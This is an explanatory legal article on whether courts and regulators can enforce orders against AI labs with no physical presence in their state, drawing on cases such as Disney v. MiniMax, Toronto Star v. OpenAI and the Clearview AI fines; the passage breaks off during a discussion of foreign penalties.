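# Enforcing an order against an AI lab that has no presence in the regulating state

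## What makes an order binding on a company abroad?

An artificial intelligence (AI) lab, a company that trains AI models and offers them to the public or other businesses, can serve customers over the internet in a country where it has no office, employees, bank account or computers. If the lab breaks that country's law, for example by training a model on protected film characters or collecting photographs of people's faces, a court or regulator there may order it to pay, change the model or stop offering it. Whether the order has any force depends on the law of jurisdiction (the rules about which state has power over whom) and on where the lab keeps its money and computers.

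An order can be binding in two senses that are easily confused. It binds a company in law when the law of the issuing state requires the company to pay or act as ordered. It binds in practice when someone can seize money or switch off machines if the company refuses. A lab abroad can legally owe a fine for years without anyone being able to collect it.

### Three powers of a state

The word "jurisdiction" is commonly used for three different powers. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook for judges, distinguishes a country's power to make its law apply to people and conduct, its power to subject them to its courts, and its power to compel compliance or punish disobedience. Each power has a different limit, so a country may have one without another.

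Of a state's powers, the power to make rules extends furthest. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains that a state may regulate conduct abroad if it has a "genuine connection" with that conduct, such as a substantial effect inside its territory. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, which the blog's *A Century of Changes in Extraterritoriality* recounts, an international court let Turkey apply its law to a French citizen aboard a French ship because that person's conduct had affected a Turkish ship. The European Union uses this power in the AI Act, its general law on AI. Article 2, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, covers every provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is. It also covers foreign providers even if only the system's output is used in the Union. Several states can claim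 the power to regulate the same lab at once, and international law has no rule for ranking their claims.

The power to judge is a court's authority to decide a case against a particular defendant. International law hardly limits this power, apart from the immunity of foreign governments, so each country's own law sets the limits. In September 2025, for example, Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios sued the Chinese lab MiniMax in a federal court in California, naming one company in Shanghai and another in Singapore as defendants. The studios alleged that the two companies had infringed copyright in film characters through Hailuo AI, a service that generates images and short videos. In May 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), the defendants' application to register MINIMAX as a US trademark was enough,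 at that early stage, for the court to hold that it could judge them.

A state's power to enforce an order is limited by its territory. It may not seize a person or property inside another state, and its police may not investigate there unless the other state consents. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ran into this limit when it fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million and ordered it to delete the data it had collected in Italy. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Garante commissioner Guido Scorza told a conference in 2025 that Clearview had "disappeared" and never answered the notices. More than two years after the decision, the Garante had collected nothing and Clearview had not deleted the data. Scorza attributed this to the lack of any international convention for enforcing an Italian regulator's decision against an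 American company.

Lawyers noticed the gap between the first power and the last long before the internet. In 1911, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a state may punish someone who causes harm in it from outside, "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power". The American Society of International Law quotes this passage.

### Personal jurisdiction, then comity

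If the California court rules for the studios, whether they collect any money from Shanghai will depend on two ideas, applied one after the other.

A court must first have personal jurisdiction, which Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Personal Jurisdiction* defines as the authority to make a binding decision about a particular person or company. This authority rests on the defendant's presence, its consent or its dealings with the place where the court sits. Without it, a court cannot bind the defendant even under the court's own law. The MINIMAX trademark dispute was about this step, and the May 2026 ruling settles it only provisionally.

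Comity is the second question, and it arises only if the winner has to seek payment or compliance abroad. The US Supreme Court defined it in *Hilton v. Guyot* (1895) as the recognition one nation gives, within its territory, to the laws and rulings of another. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* quotes the Court's explanation that comity is neither an absolute obligation nor mere courtesy and good will. If the studios asked a Shanghai court to collect, it would decide under Chinese law, and the California judgment alone could not oblige it to agree. If it agreed, it would recognise the judgment as valid and then enforce it using its own powers over the company.

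Comity can also work against an order. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on International Comity* distinguishes doctrines that lead a court to accept foreign decisions from doctrines that lead it to hold back, such as by declining a case that a foreign court is already hearing. So a lab abroad may cite comity in the first court as a reason to leave the matter to someone else, and may argue in its home court that comity towards foreign judgments has limits.

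### Consent, property and statute

The common shorthand that a foreign ruling binds a company only through personal jurisdiction or comity is roughly right for private lawsuits, but it needs some adjustment for cases involving property or regulators.

A company's consent is enough to give a court personal jurisdiction over it. The company can consent in advance, through a contract clause that names a court, or afterwards, by appearing in court and arguing the case without objecting to jurisdiction. A 2023 US Supreme Court decision also allows a US state to treat registration to do business there as consent. In the MiniMax case, the Singapore company Nanonoble may have consented by arguing the case. *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* (MLex, 2026) reports that, in the motions of April 2026, the Chinese company objected to jurisdiction while Nanonoble argued about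 copyright. A defendant that argues about copyright without objecting to jurisdiction gives up the objection. But Loeb & Loeb attribute the objection to both companies, so it is not certain that Nanonoble gave it up.

Property is an exception. A court can decide who owns property in its territory without having authority over the owner personally, and the decision binds the owner only with respect to that property. American courts have largely stopped letting claimants use a defendant's property to establish jurisdiction over unrelated claims, which narrows the exception in the United States. Property matters more when a judgment is enforced. The American Society of International Law notes that the United States may enforce a foreign judgment against assets in the country even if its own courts would have had no personal jurisdiction over the original case. By the same logic, a lab that loses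 a case abroad could have its bank balance seized in a third country where it has no other ties.

Regulators raise a harder problem, because they act under statutes and often before any court is involved. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, fined Clearview £7.5 million and served it with an enforcement notice, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A first tribunal held in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction to do either. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) reversed that decision based on the wording of UK data protection law, which applies to a foreign company whose handling of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The judges read "monitoring" to include automatically collecting,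 sorting and storing faces for possible later use, with no human watching. They also held that the law covers a company whose data processing relates to monitoring by its clients. On that reading the Commissioner had the power to issue both the fine and the enforcement notice, although Clearview is American and its clients are outside the UK. The judges sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide whether the fine and the notice were justified.

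Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal opened a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that one ground of appeal is that the law does not cover work done for foreign state clients such as police forces. The appeal will decide only whether the Commissioner had the power under UK law to issue the notices. If Clearview loses, the first tribunal must still decide whether the notices were justified, and neither ruling will bind an American court.

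Some American lawyers deny that such notices bind at all. Byrne, in *The Law of the Webserver is the Law of the Website*, argues that demands European regulators send by email have no legal force in the United States, and proposes as a general rule that the law of the server is the law of the site. Byrne is an advocate on this question, representing the message board 4chan in its suit against Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator. The main authority is a February 2025 ruling in *Trump Media v. De Moraes*, about orders from a Brazilian judge to American social media companies. The US court refused the companies emergency relief but stated that they had no duty to comply, because nobody had served the orders through the treaties on delivering legal papers abroad or taken steps to have them adopted in the United States.

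That reasoning is narrower than Byrne's rule, because it concerns missing steps and leaves open what would happen if Brazil took them. It also doesn't establish that a state may regulate only the servers on its own soil, which would be hard to reconcile with a century of law on regulating foreign conduct that has domestic effects. Byrne is right on the practical point, though. The UK tribunal was considering duties under UK law and the American court duties under American law, and the same notice can be binding in one country and have no legal force in the other. An order can draw its force within the issuing state from personal jurisdiction, property or a statute, but to have force abroad it needs another state's agreement, through comity or a treaty.

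### Four kinds of order

The type of order determines what a state needs to get hold of. *Damages* are compensation that a court awards to whoever the lab has harmed, such as a film studio. A *regulator's fine* is a penalty that the state usually keeps, and foreign courts are warier of collecting another state's penalties than of collecting private debts. Seizing enough money once satisfies either order.

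An *injunction* is an order to do something or to stop doing it, such as an order to delete a dataset, retrain a model or block certain outputs. The enforcement notice in the UK case is a regulator's version of one. These orders can harm a company far more than a fine. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview argues an order to delete data could end its business. They are also harder to carry out by force, since somebody with access to the system has to do the work. A court normally backs an injunction with the threat of further fines, or of prison for the people responsible, so the threat is weak against a lab with neither money nor staff in the country.

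*Withdrawal from the market* means that the lab stops serving one country but continues elsewhere. The lab can do this itself by geo-blocking, which means refusing users who appear to be in that country. If the lab won't do so, the state can turn to intermediaries such as app stores and network operators. A company may also withdraw without being ordered to. According to Byrne, the American image-sharing site Imgur left the UK in response to a threatened fine. Byrne counts this as defiance, although British users still lost the service.

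### Where the parts of a lab lie

An AI lab can spread its operations across several places, whereas a factory has most of what a court might want to seize on one site. MiniMax, for example, has its headquarters in Shanghai, and Nanonoble is in Singapore. *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes a passage from the case that describes Nanonoble as operating "at the direction and under the control of MiniMax". Paid partners advertised the service on Instagram.

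Some of the parts are specific to AI. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that a lab uses to train a model and then for inference, the work of answering requests. Customers send those requests through the API, an online interface. The training, the inference and the customers can each be on a different continent.

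| Part of the lab | What a state can do if it has a hold on this part | Orders that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Company (the legal entity) | Bind it directly, or dissolve it | All four |
| Staff | Punish the people who disobey | Injunction |
| Money | Seize it | Damages, fine |
| Weights | Have the model altered or deleted | Injunction to change or delete a model |
| Training compute | Stop work on the next model | Injunction against further training |
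| Inference compute | Switch the service off | Injunction to stop, withdrawal |
| API | Filter requests by country or by content | Withdrawal, injunction on outputs |
| Customers | Forbid use, or cut off access and payments | Withdrawal |

Because money is interchangeable, a creditor needs to find enough of it in only one cooperative country. An order to delete a model, however, fails if a single copy of the weights survives on a machine that the state cannot reach. Withdrawal requires the least reach abroad, because the affected customers are inside the state that issues the order, so a state with no hold on a lab tends to resort to it. The Garante blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in Italy in 2025, and Scorza told IAPP's conference that there was little more it could do once the company had denied that European data protection law applied to it.

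### What "no physical presence" means

A lab has no physical presence in a state when its offices, staff, money, weights and computers are all elsewhere, and it has only customers and an internet connection there. It may still have legal ties to the state. In the MiniMax case, a trademark application was enough to keep the defendants in court.

Even when a court has jurisdiction, a defendant's absence can delay the case because the court papers have to reach it through official channels. Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit* reports that the studios' specialists estimated delivery in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months. In December 2025 the judge threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed since the studios filed it. The defendants filed their motions by 10 April 2026, about seven months after the complaint, so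 the estimate was somewhat pessimistic.

If a foreign company has a bank account in the state, claimants and regulators can collect damages and fines from it, up to the balance. If Clearview had kept €20 million in Milan, the Garante could have collected from that money. The account would have been little help in enforcing the order to delete the data, unless the Garante could keep adding fines until Clearview complied.

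A local subsidiary gives the state more power. The state can bind the subsidiary, seize what it owns and punish its managers. But the subsidiary is a separate company in law, so jurisdiction over it does not automatically extend to the parent that holds the model weights. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Hyundai, Kia Parent Cos. Can't Slip Theft MDL* reports that an American appeals court recently revived insurers' claims against the Korean parent companies of Hyundai and Kia over cars that were easy to steal, but told the lower court to analyse further whether it had jurisdiction over the parents. A subsidiary probably helps a regulator more by giving the parent something to lose than by bringing the parent under the state's jurisdiction. Byrne, a critic of European regulators, concedes that the big American technology companies have been willing to follow European rules because they have establishments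 in Europe.

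## When does a court have jurisdiction over a lab with no local office?

If a lab has no local office or subsidiary and doesn't consent to jurisdiction, a court has to base personal jurisdiction on what the lab has done in or towards the state. Labs have argued that training a model abroad and answering requests over the internet is not enough to establish jurisdiction. Courts in California and Ontario rejected versions of that argument between November 2025 and November 2026, though they applied different tests.

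### The American test

The American test goes back to *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945). International Shoe had its headquarters in Missouri and no office in Washington State, but about a dozen of its salesmen worked there, and the state wanted the company to pay into its unemployment fund. The Supreme Court held that courts in a US state can judge a company that has "minimum contacts" with the state, provided it is fair to sue the company there. How much contact a court needs depends on whether it claims general or specific jurisdiction.

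A court with general jurisdiction over a company can hear any claim against it, including one about events abroad. In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), Argentine residents sued the German carmaker in California over its Argentine subsidiary's alleged part in killings and torture under the military dictatorship. Daimler sold many cars in California through an American subsidiary, but the Supreme Court held that those sales did not give California courts general jurisdiction. A company faces general jurisdiction only where it is "essentially at home", which normally means where it is registered and where it has its headquarters. A lab registered and based in Shanghai is not at home anywhere in the United States, however many Americans use its chatbot.

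Plaintiffs are left with specific jurisdiction, which covers only claims connected to the company's dealings with the place. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California and eight other western states, has three requirements. The defendant must have purposely directed its conduct at the state or chosen to do business there, the claim must arise from or relate to that conduct, and it must be reasonable to make the defendant defend the case there. Copyright cases usually involve a dispute over "purposeful direction", which requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant acted intentionally, expressly aimed the act at the state, and knew that the harm was likely to fall there.

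Knowing where the victim lives does not satisfy this test. In *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), a police officer at Atlanta's airport had seized about $97,000 in cash from two gamblers on their way to Las Vegas. The Supreme Court held that Nevada's courts had no jurisdiction over the officer, because his only connection to the state was that he had taken money from people travelling there. A lab would have a similar defence in Nevada if its model produced a fake image of a Nevada resident for a user in Texas.

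Website owners had long relied on a related defence, that a site open to everyone is aimed at nobody in particular. The Ninth Circuit narrowed that defence in April 2025 in *Briskin v. Shopify*. Brandon Briskin, a Californian, had used a phone to buy from a California retailer. Shopify, a Canadian company that processes payments for online shops, allegedly installed tracking software on the phone and used the data to profile the buyer. A three-judge panel had ruled for Shopify because the company treated California like everywhere else. A larger panel reversed by ten votes to one. It held that a company can expressly aim at a state without singling it out, and relied on the allegation that Shopify knew the phone was in California when it installed the software. The ruling matters to AI labs because they also deal with users everywhere on the same terms and usually learn roughly where each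 user is.

### Counting contacts with the whole country

A foreign lab may have too few dealings in any one US state to give that state's courts jurisdiction. Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal court count the lab's contacts with the whole country instead. The claim must arise under federal law, the lab must not be subject to jurisdiction in any state's courts, and the result must be consistent with the Constitution. Copyright, patent and federal trademark claims qualify. Most claims for breach of contract or personal injury do not, because they arise under state law.

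Proving that none of the 50 states has jurisdiction would be tedious, so many courts put the burden on the defendant. In a patent case against the chip company Realtek, which Winston & Strawn's *Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Personal Jurisdiction* summarises, the court held that the defendant could not escape Rule 4(k)(2) by "simply naming another state" and had to identify a place where the plaintiff could actually have sued. A foreign lab can therefore defeat the rule only by showing that some other American court could hear the case.

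The Ninth Circuit has applied the rule to foreign companies with modest American operations. For the Australian cosmetics seller Alya Skin, social media promotion was among the contacts that counted, according to The TMCA's *Influenced by Social Media Marketing, the Ninth Circuit Finds Personal Jurisdiction*. In another case, a California music business accused the Vietnamese company VNG of infringing its copyright. The evidence included tens of thousands of downloads of VNG's app on Android phones alone, according to IP Update's *Rule 4(k)(2)*. The trial court dismissed the case after considering only VNG's contacts with California, but the appeals court reversed after considering its contacts with the whole country.

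*Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025, may widen the rule further. American victims of attacks in Israel had sued the PLO and the Palestinian Authority, and an appeals court had thrown out a $655 million judgment because the two bodies had too little contact with the United States. Congress responded in 2019 with a statute that treats them as consenting to jurisdiction if they make certain payments connected with attacks on Americans or carry on certain activities on American soil. The Supreme Court upheld the statute. It reasoned that the minimum contacts test comes from the Fourteenth Amendment, which restrains the US states, partly to stop them intruding on one another. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment, which restrains the federal government, does not impose the same test, but it declined to say what limits that amendment does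 impose.

After *Fuld*, a plaintiff using Rule 4(k)(2) can argue that it no longer needs to show minimum contacts, because the Fifth Amendment governs these cases. The argument is weaker for Rule 4(k)(2) because it is a general rule of procedure, while the statute in *Fuld* named two bodies and concerned foreign policy. *Fuld* seems more important for what it might allow Congress to do. For example, a statute could treat a foreign lab that offers a model to Americans as consenting to American jurisdiction, and the lab would find that harder to challenge than before. Nobody has yet tested how far such a statute could go.

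### The trademark application in Disney v. MiniMax

The studios' case against MiniMax shows that a court may need little to find jurisdiction under this test. According to Loeb & Loeb, MiniMax and its Singapore affiliate, Nanonoble, argued that the court had no personal jurisdiction, that the studios had not plausibly claimed valid copyrights in the characters separately from the films, and that the studios' theory of infringement through training and outputs was inadequate. Judge Blumenfeld rejected all three arguments on 22 May 2026, a date that Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) confirms.

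To decide jurisdiction, the judge asked whether the defendants had minimum contacts with the United States as a whole. The judge used this older test 11 months after *Fuld*, so that decision had not displaced it in this court. The judge based the finding on the trademark application, although the studios could also point to advertising on TikTok and Instagram that used their characters, and to MiniMax's marketing of its service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket".

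A US trademark application is good evidence that a company intends to do business in America. The law requires the applicant to state that it uses the mark in American commerce or genuinely intends to, so a company that has applied can hardly claim that Americans only found its website by chance. The application's connection to the studios' claims is less obvious, because they allege that MiniMax copied their characters, not that the name MINIMAX infringes anything. The link is presumably that MiniMax sought to protect the name under which it would sell the tool that allegedly does the copying. A higher court might find that connection weak, but the studios could then rely on the advertising, which used the characters themselves.

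The ruling is provisional because the studios needed only a prima facie showing at this stage, meaning facts that would support jurisdiction if true. MiniMax can still dispute those facts, and the studios would have to prove them at a hearing or trial. The infringement finding is also provisional. The court found the claim plausible based on images that the studios' own lawyers had obtained by prompting Hailuo AI. Such images would be weaker evidence that MiniMax had sought American customers, because American courts are wary of letting plaintiffs create jurisdiction through their own purchases.

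MLex reported that only the Shanghai company objected to jurisdiction, and two accounts of the ruling are consistent with that. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), a short summary, attributes the trademark filings to the Shanghai company alone, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports a finding of jurisdiction over that company. If MLex is right, Nanonoble, the Singapore affiliate, gave up the objection, and the ruling leaves open whether the court could have exercised jurisdiction over it had it objected.

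### The Canadian test in Toronto Star v. OpenAI

Under *Club Resorts v. Van Breda*, a 2012 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, a Canadian court presumes that it has jurisdiction if the plaintiff shows a good arguable case for any one of four connections: the defendant lives in the province, the defendant carries on business there, the defendant committed the wrong there, or a contract connected with the dispute was made there. Courts have added a fifth connection, property in the province that relates to the claim. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the connection is too weak to be "real and substantial". If the rebuttal fails, the defendant can still ask the court to step aside for a clearly more appropriate court elsewhere.

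In November 2024, a group of Canadian news organisations, including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail and the CBC, sued ten OpenAI companies in Ontario. They alleged that OpenAI had copied their articles from the web to train its models, and claimed for copyright infringement, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. According to Castanet's *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*, OpenAI replied that it was not located in Ontario, did no business there, and had done its crawling and training elsewhere.

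Justice Kimmel rejected these arguments for most of the defendants on 7 November 2025. *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), by Lenczner Slaght, which represents the publishers, gives the fullest account of the reasoning on OpenAI's business. The judge found that several OpenAI companies carried on business in Ontario because they crawled Canadian websites, used the material to develop models, improved those models with prompts from Ontario users, and advertised to and contracted with customers there. Wolanski and Taillieu, in *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*, add that OpenAI held Canadian trademark registrations. Trademarks counted against the lab in both countries, but in Ontario they were one of several factors.

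The judge found a good arguable case for two more connections, that some of the wrongs had occurred in Ontario and that the publishers' terms of use had created contracts there with the OpenAI companies that visited their sites. The contract finding is unusual because the visitor was software. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, objects that the court never examined whether OpenAI knew of the terms or how a crawler could accept them. Canadian courts have disagreed about whether to enforce terms that a website merely posts. A court in British Columbia enforced them against a company that had scraped a site and used similar terms itself, while the Federal Court refused to enforce the terms of a news service that had not brought them to its subscribers' attention.

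The court kept six companies in the case, including OpenAI Inc and OpenAI OpCo LLC. It released the other four because the publishers had not established that they were involved in the alleged conduct. Lenczner Slaght explain that a Canadian court must normally find a connection for each defendant separately, unless the plaintiff alleges something like agency, fraud or a conspiracy under one controlling mind. A lab that divides its business among many companies can therefore keep some of them out of court, but probably not the ones that run the crawler or sell the service.

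The publishers argued that OpenAI had submitted to the court by contesting the court's power over the subject matter as well as over the company. The judge disagreed, saying that submission "is not entrapment" and requires a deliberate choice. The judge also declined to send the case to the United States because the claims concerned Canadian law, no parallel American case was under way, and there was no evidence that a Canadian judgment would be unenforceable. Wolanski and Taillieu list that last point among the reasons for keeping the case, but it doesn't settle whether a court in the lab's home country would enforce the judgment.

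Sookman also criticises the finding that OpenAI carried on business in Ontario. Justice Kimmel relied on *Equustek*, in which courts in British Columbia had asserted jurisdiction over Google although its servers and staff were elsewhere. Sookman argues that later Supreme Court decisions require a physical presence, and that Justice Kimmel did not mention them. That objection would have helped almost any foreign lab, but the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

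### Jurisdiction over the lab but no claim under the statute

OpenAI argued that Canada's Copyright Act stops at the border and that the court therefore had no power over the subject matter. Justice Kimmel treated the Act's reach as irrelevant to that power. The judge did not decide whether the Act covers what OpenAI did, and left OpenAI free to raise the issue later. The court therefore established its power to judge the case but postponed the question of Canada's power to make rules.

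Eleven days after the appeal ruling, another court decided a case on the postponed question. Sookman reports that on 24 November 2026 Justice Gagné of Canada's Federal Court struck out the claim in *Clare v. Meta Platforms*, a proposed class action over AI training. According to *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), a news item from the writing-software company Entangled Text, the court did so because the copying and the training of Meta's Llama models had taken place in the United States. Similar suits continue in British Columbia and Quebec, where Meta made the same argument at a hearing in October.

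The disagreement is about where copying over the internet happens. The Supreme Court of Canada held in a case brought by the music society SOCAN that Canadian law can cover an online transmission if Canada is either the sending or the receiving country. Justice Kimmel relied on that case. Sookman points out that it concerned the right to communicate a work to the public, and that under later Federal Court decisions, whether Canadian law covers a reproduction depends only on where someone fixes the copy in material form. On that view, a lab that downloads Canadian articles straight onto servers in Iowa has copied them in Iowa.

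If that view prevails, labs can escape Canadian copyright claims over training by choosing where to put their computers. The publishers would still have their contract and unjust enrichment claims, which don't depend on where the copy is located, although OpenAI may argue that the Copyright Act displaces them. The *Clare* ruling makes it hard to accept the summary in National Law Review's *No Office, No Problem* (2026), which says that Canadian courts may assert jurisdiction wherever a company's services affect Canadian intellectual property or users. They may, but the plaintiff can still lose if it cannot show that the lab broke a law in Canada.

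### Delivering the papers

A court also needs to know that the defendant has received formal notice of the lawsuit, which lawyers call service. The Hague Service Convention of 1965 is the main instrument for serving defendants abroad, and it binds the United States, Canada, China and most other large economies. The plaintiff sends the documents, usually with a translation, to a central authority in the defendant's country, which delivers them under local law and returns a certificate. The Convention also permits service by post unless the receiving country objects, as China has.

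These steps take months, as they did in the MiniMax case. The 90-day limit on service in the American federal rules does not apply to service abroad, but a judge can still dismiss the case if the plaintiff neglects service. In the Realtek case, the plaintiff had to use letters rogatory, formal requests from one country's courts to another's, because Taiwan is outside the Convention. Winston & Strawn report that the plaintiff waited 14 months after starting this process before asking to serve the company another way, and that the court found the delay reasonable.

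Serving the lab by email would be quicker. American federal rules let a judge order service abroad by any means that international agreements don't prohibit. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit approved email service on a Costa Rican gambling business whose street address could not be found and which preferred to be contacted by email. Costa Rica had not then joined the Hague Service Convention, which was drafted before email existed and doesn't mention it. American judges disagree about whether a member country that objects to service by post has also ruled out email. China has objected to service by post, so whether a studio can serve a Chinese lab by email may depend on the judge.

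A plaintiff can sometimes avoid the delay. If the lab has a subsidiary in the United States, the plaintiff may be able to serve the subsidiary on the parent's behalf, without sending papers abroad. The Convention does not apply if the defendant's address is unknown. If six months pass without a certificate despite reasonable efforts to get one, an American court may enter a default judgment in the defendant's absence.

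The lawsuit against ClothOff, an app that uses AI to turn photographs of people into fake nudes, involves most of these difficulties. A New Jersey girl, now 17, sued its makers in federal court in New Jersey with help from Yale Law School, after classmates allegedly used the app on photographs of her and other girls. New Jersey 101.5 reports that the defendants are a British Virgin Islands company called AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 and two developers who apparently live in Minsk, Belarus. The Convention covers both places. Companies in the British Virgin Islands must keep a registered agent there, so the company has an address for court papers. The developers are harder to serve because the plaintiff has to find them and then rely on the Belarusian authorities to deliver the papers.

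Jurisdiction is arguable too. The app's users in New Jersey harmed people there, and ClothOff sells extra features and has advertised on TikTok. But New Jersey is outside the Ninth Circuit, so *Briskin* does not bind the court. For any claims under federal law, Rule 4(k)(2) would let the plaintiff rely on customers across the country, and the app had over three million users worldwide in November 2024. The defendants may not appear. A default judgment would then be easy to get but open to challenge, because a defendant who has never appeared may still contest the court's jurisdiction when somebody tries to enforce the judgment. The plaintiff also wants the site removed from the internet, which the court can't achieve by ordering a company in Tortola and two people in Minsk to do it if they ignore its orders.

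### Four situations

Jurisdiction is easiest to establish when the lab has a paying API customer in the state. The lab has a contract with the customer, takes payment and knows where the customer is, so Ontario would presume jurisdiction and an American court would probably find purposeful dealings. After *Daimler*, however, those dealings support only related claims. A customer in Ohio could sue there over a faulty service, but an author could not rely on that customer to bring an unrelated claim about training data there. The link between the claim and the dealings need not be strictly causal. In 2021 the Supreme Court let Montana courts hear a claim over a Ford car first sold in another state, because Ford sold the same model in Montana.

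Jurisdiction is harder to establish if the injured person uses an app that someone else built on the lab's API. *Briskin* helps the plaintiff somewhat, since Shopify also worked in the background of another company's shop. But Shopify allegedly put its own software on the buyer's phone, whereas a lab behind an API may only receive text from the app's developer and not know who or where the user is.

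A lab's only link to the state may be a free chatbot that people there can use. American courts have been reluctant to find jurisdiction on this basis alone. In *AMA Multimedia v. Wanat* (2020), the Ninth Circuit refused to let an American company sue the Polish operator of a free video site over copyright, although nearly a fifth of the visitors were American. *Briskin* has since weakened that reasoning, at least where the operator takes something from a device it knows is in the state. Chatbots also involve more contact than video sites do. The lab runs its model for each request, often through an account, and may keep the conversation for training. Justice Kimmel counted prompts from Ontario users as part of OpenAI's business there, so in Canada a free service is probably enough if the lab trains on the conversations. In the United States, the outcome depends more on how many people use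 the chatbot and whether the lab sought them out.

*Training abroad on local data.* In these cases a court may well have jurisdiction, but the plaintiff may still lose. An Ontario court accepted crawling as a connection, but *Clare* suggests that Canadian copyright law does not cover copying on foreign machines. American copyright law has a similar limit, which MiniMax could still raise against the training claim if the training took place in China. The studios' output claim is safer, because American users receive the images in the United States. In *Spanski v. Telewizja Polska* (2018), a federal appeals court held a Polish broadcaster liable under American copyright law for streaming programmes from Poland to American viewers. Data protection law can reach further, as Clearview found in the UK, because legislators wrote it to cover foreign companies that monitor local people.

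*Harm in the state from a lab that blocks its users.* A lab that geo-blocks a state has good evidence that it is not targeting that state, and the evidence may hold even if some users get through. In 2017 a federal court in Washington, D.C., dismissed a copyright suit against the Chinese video company Youku Tudou, which blocked much of its content in the United States but had let American viewers watch the three films in dispute. If a user gets around the block, or someone in another country makes a fake image of a local person, *Walden* suggests that the victim's address will not give an American court jurisdiction. A Canadian court might presume jurisdiction because the wrong arguably took place where the victim suffered, and the lab would cite its blocking in rebuttal.

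Blocking users only helps with claims about use, though. A lab that refuses every user in Ontario while its crawler keeps collecting from Ontario websites still has one of the connections that Justice Kimmel relied on. It would have to stop the crawler too, and even then it could face a claim over what it had already collected.

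## Will courts in the lab's own country enforce the order?

If the Toronto Star and the other publishers win damages in Ontario and OpenAI refuses to pay, they will probably have to ask a court in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, to enforce the judgment. They would be in the same position as the film studios trying to collect from MiniMax in Shanghai. Courts grant such requests far more readily for damages than for fines or injunctions, and one country's courts may refuse to enforce a judgment that another's would enforce.

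### What the enforcing court checks

The American rules grew out of *Hilton v. Guyot*, an 1895 Supreme Court case on comity. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, the New York firm A. T. Stewart contested a Paris glove maker's claims for unpaid bills in a French court, lost, and withdrew its assets from France without paying. The glove maker's liquidator then sued in New York for about $195,000. The Supreme Court held that an American court should not retry a foreign case merely because the loser says the foreign judges got the facts or the law wrong. The loser has to show a more basic defect, such as lack of jurisdiction or notice, prejudice, or fraud. The Court still ruled for Stewart's successors, by five votes to four, because the majority required reciprocity and French courts would have retried an American judgment from the beginning.

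State law now governs the question, and most states have dropped the reciprocity requirement. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*, 38 states and the District of Columbia had adopted one of two uniform acts on foreign money judgments by May 2026, and only five of them had added a reciprocity requirement. California uses the newer act, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act* (2005). Under it, a court must recognise a final foreign judgment for a sum of money unless the losing party proves a ground for refusal.

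The court must refuse to enforce the order if the foreign country's judicial system as a whole lacks impartial courts or fair procedures, or if the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the defendant or the subject matter. It may refuse on other grounds, including late notice, fraud that kept the defendant from presenting its case, corruption, breach of an arbitration clause, and conflict with public policy. The lack of a jury, different rules of evidence, and a claim that the foreign judge misread the foreign statute are not sufficient grounds for refusal.

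Jurisdiction is the ground most likely to help an absent lab, because an American court applies American constitutional standards rather than the foreign court's test. The 2005 Act lists six connections that are always enough, including a voluntary appearance, a prior agreement to use that court, and a local office whose business gave rise to the claim. A lab with no local office that objects to jurisdiction may have none of the six. The court can accept other connections, so the publishers would argue that OpenAI's dealings with Canada satisfy the minimum contacts test. OpenAI's customers and advertising in Ontario would help their case. But their claims are mainly about crawling, and an American judge could ask whether OpenAI targeted Canada when it collected their articles or merely harmed companies that happened to be Canadian.

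### Damages and fines

American courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's fines, and *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) set the test for what counts as a penalty. Collis Huntington had lent money to a New York company. Henry Attrill, one of its directors, had signed a false statement that the shareholders had paid in all the capital, which made him personally liable for the company's debts under New York law. Huntington won about $100,000 in New York and tried to collect it in Maryland, but the state's highest court refused because it considered the liability a penalty. The US Supreme Court reversed, holding that a law is penal if its purpose is to punish an offence against the public, but not if it compensates an injured person, however harsh it is. Huntington also tried to collect in Ontario, and in 1893 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, reached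 the same conclusion.

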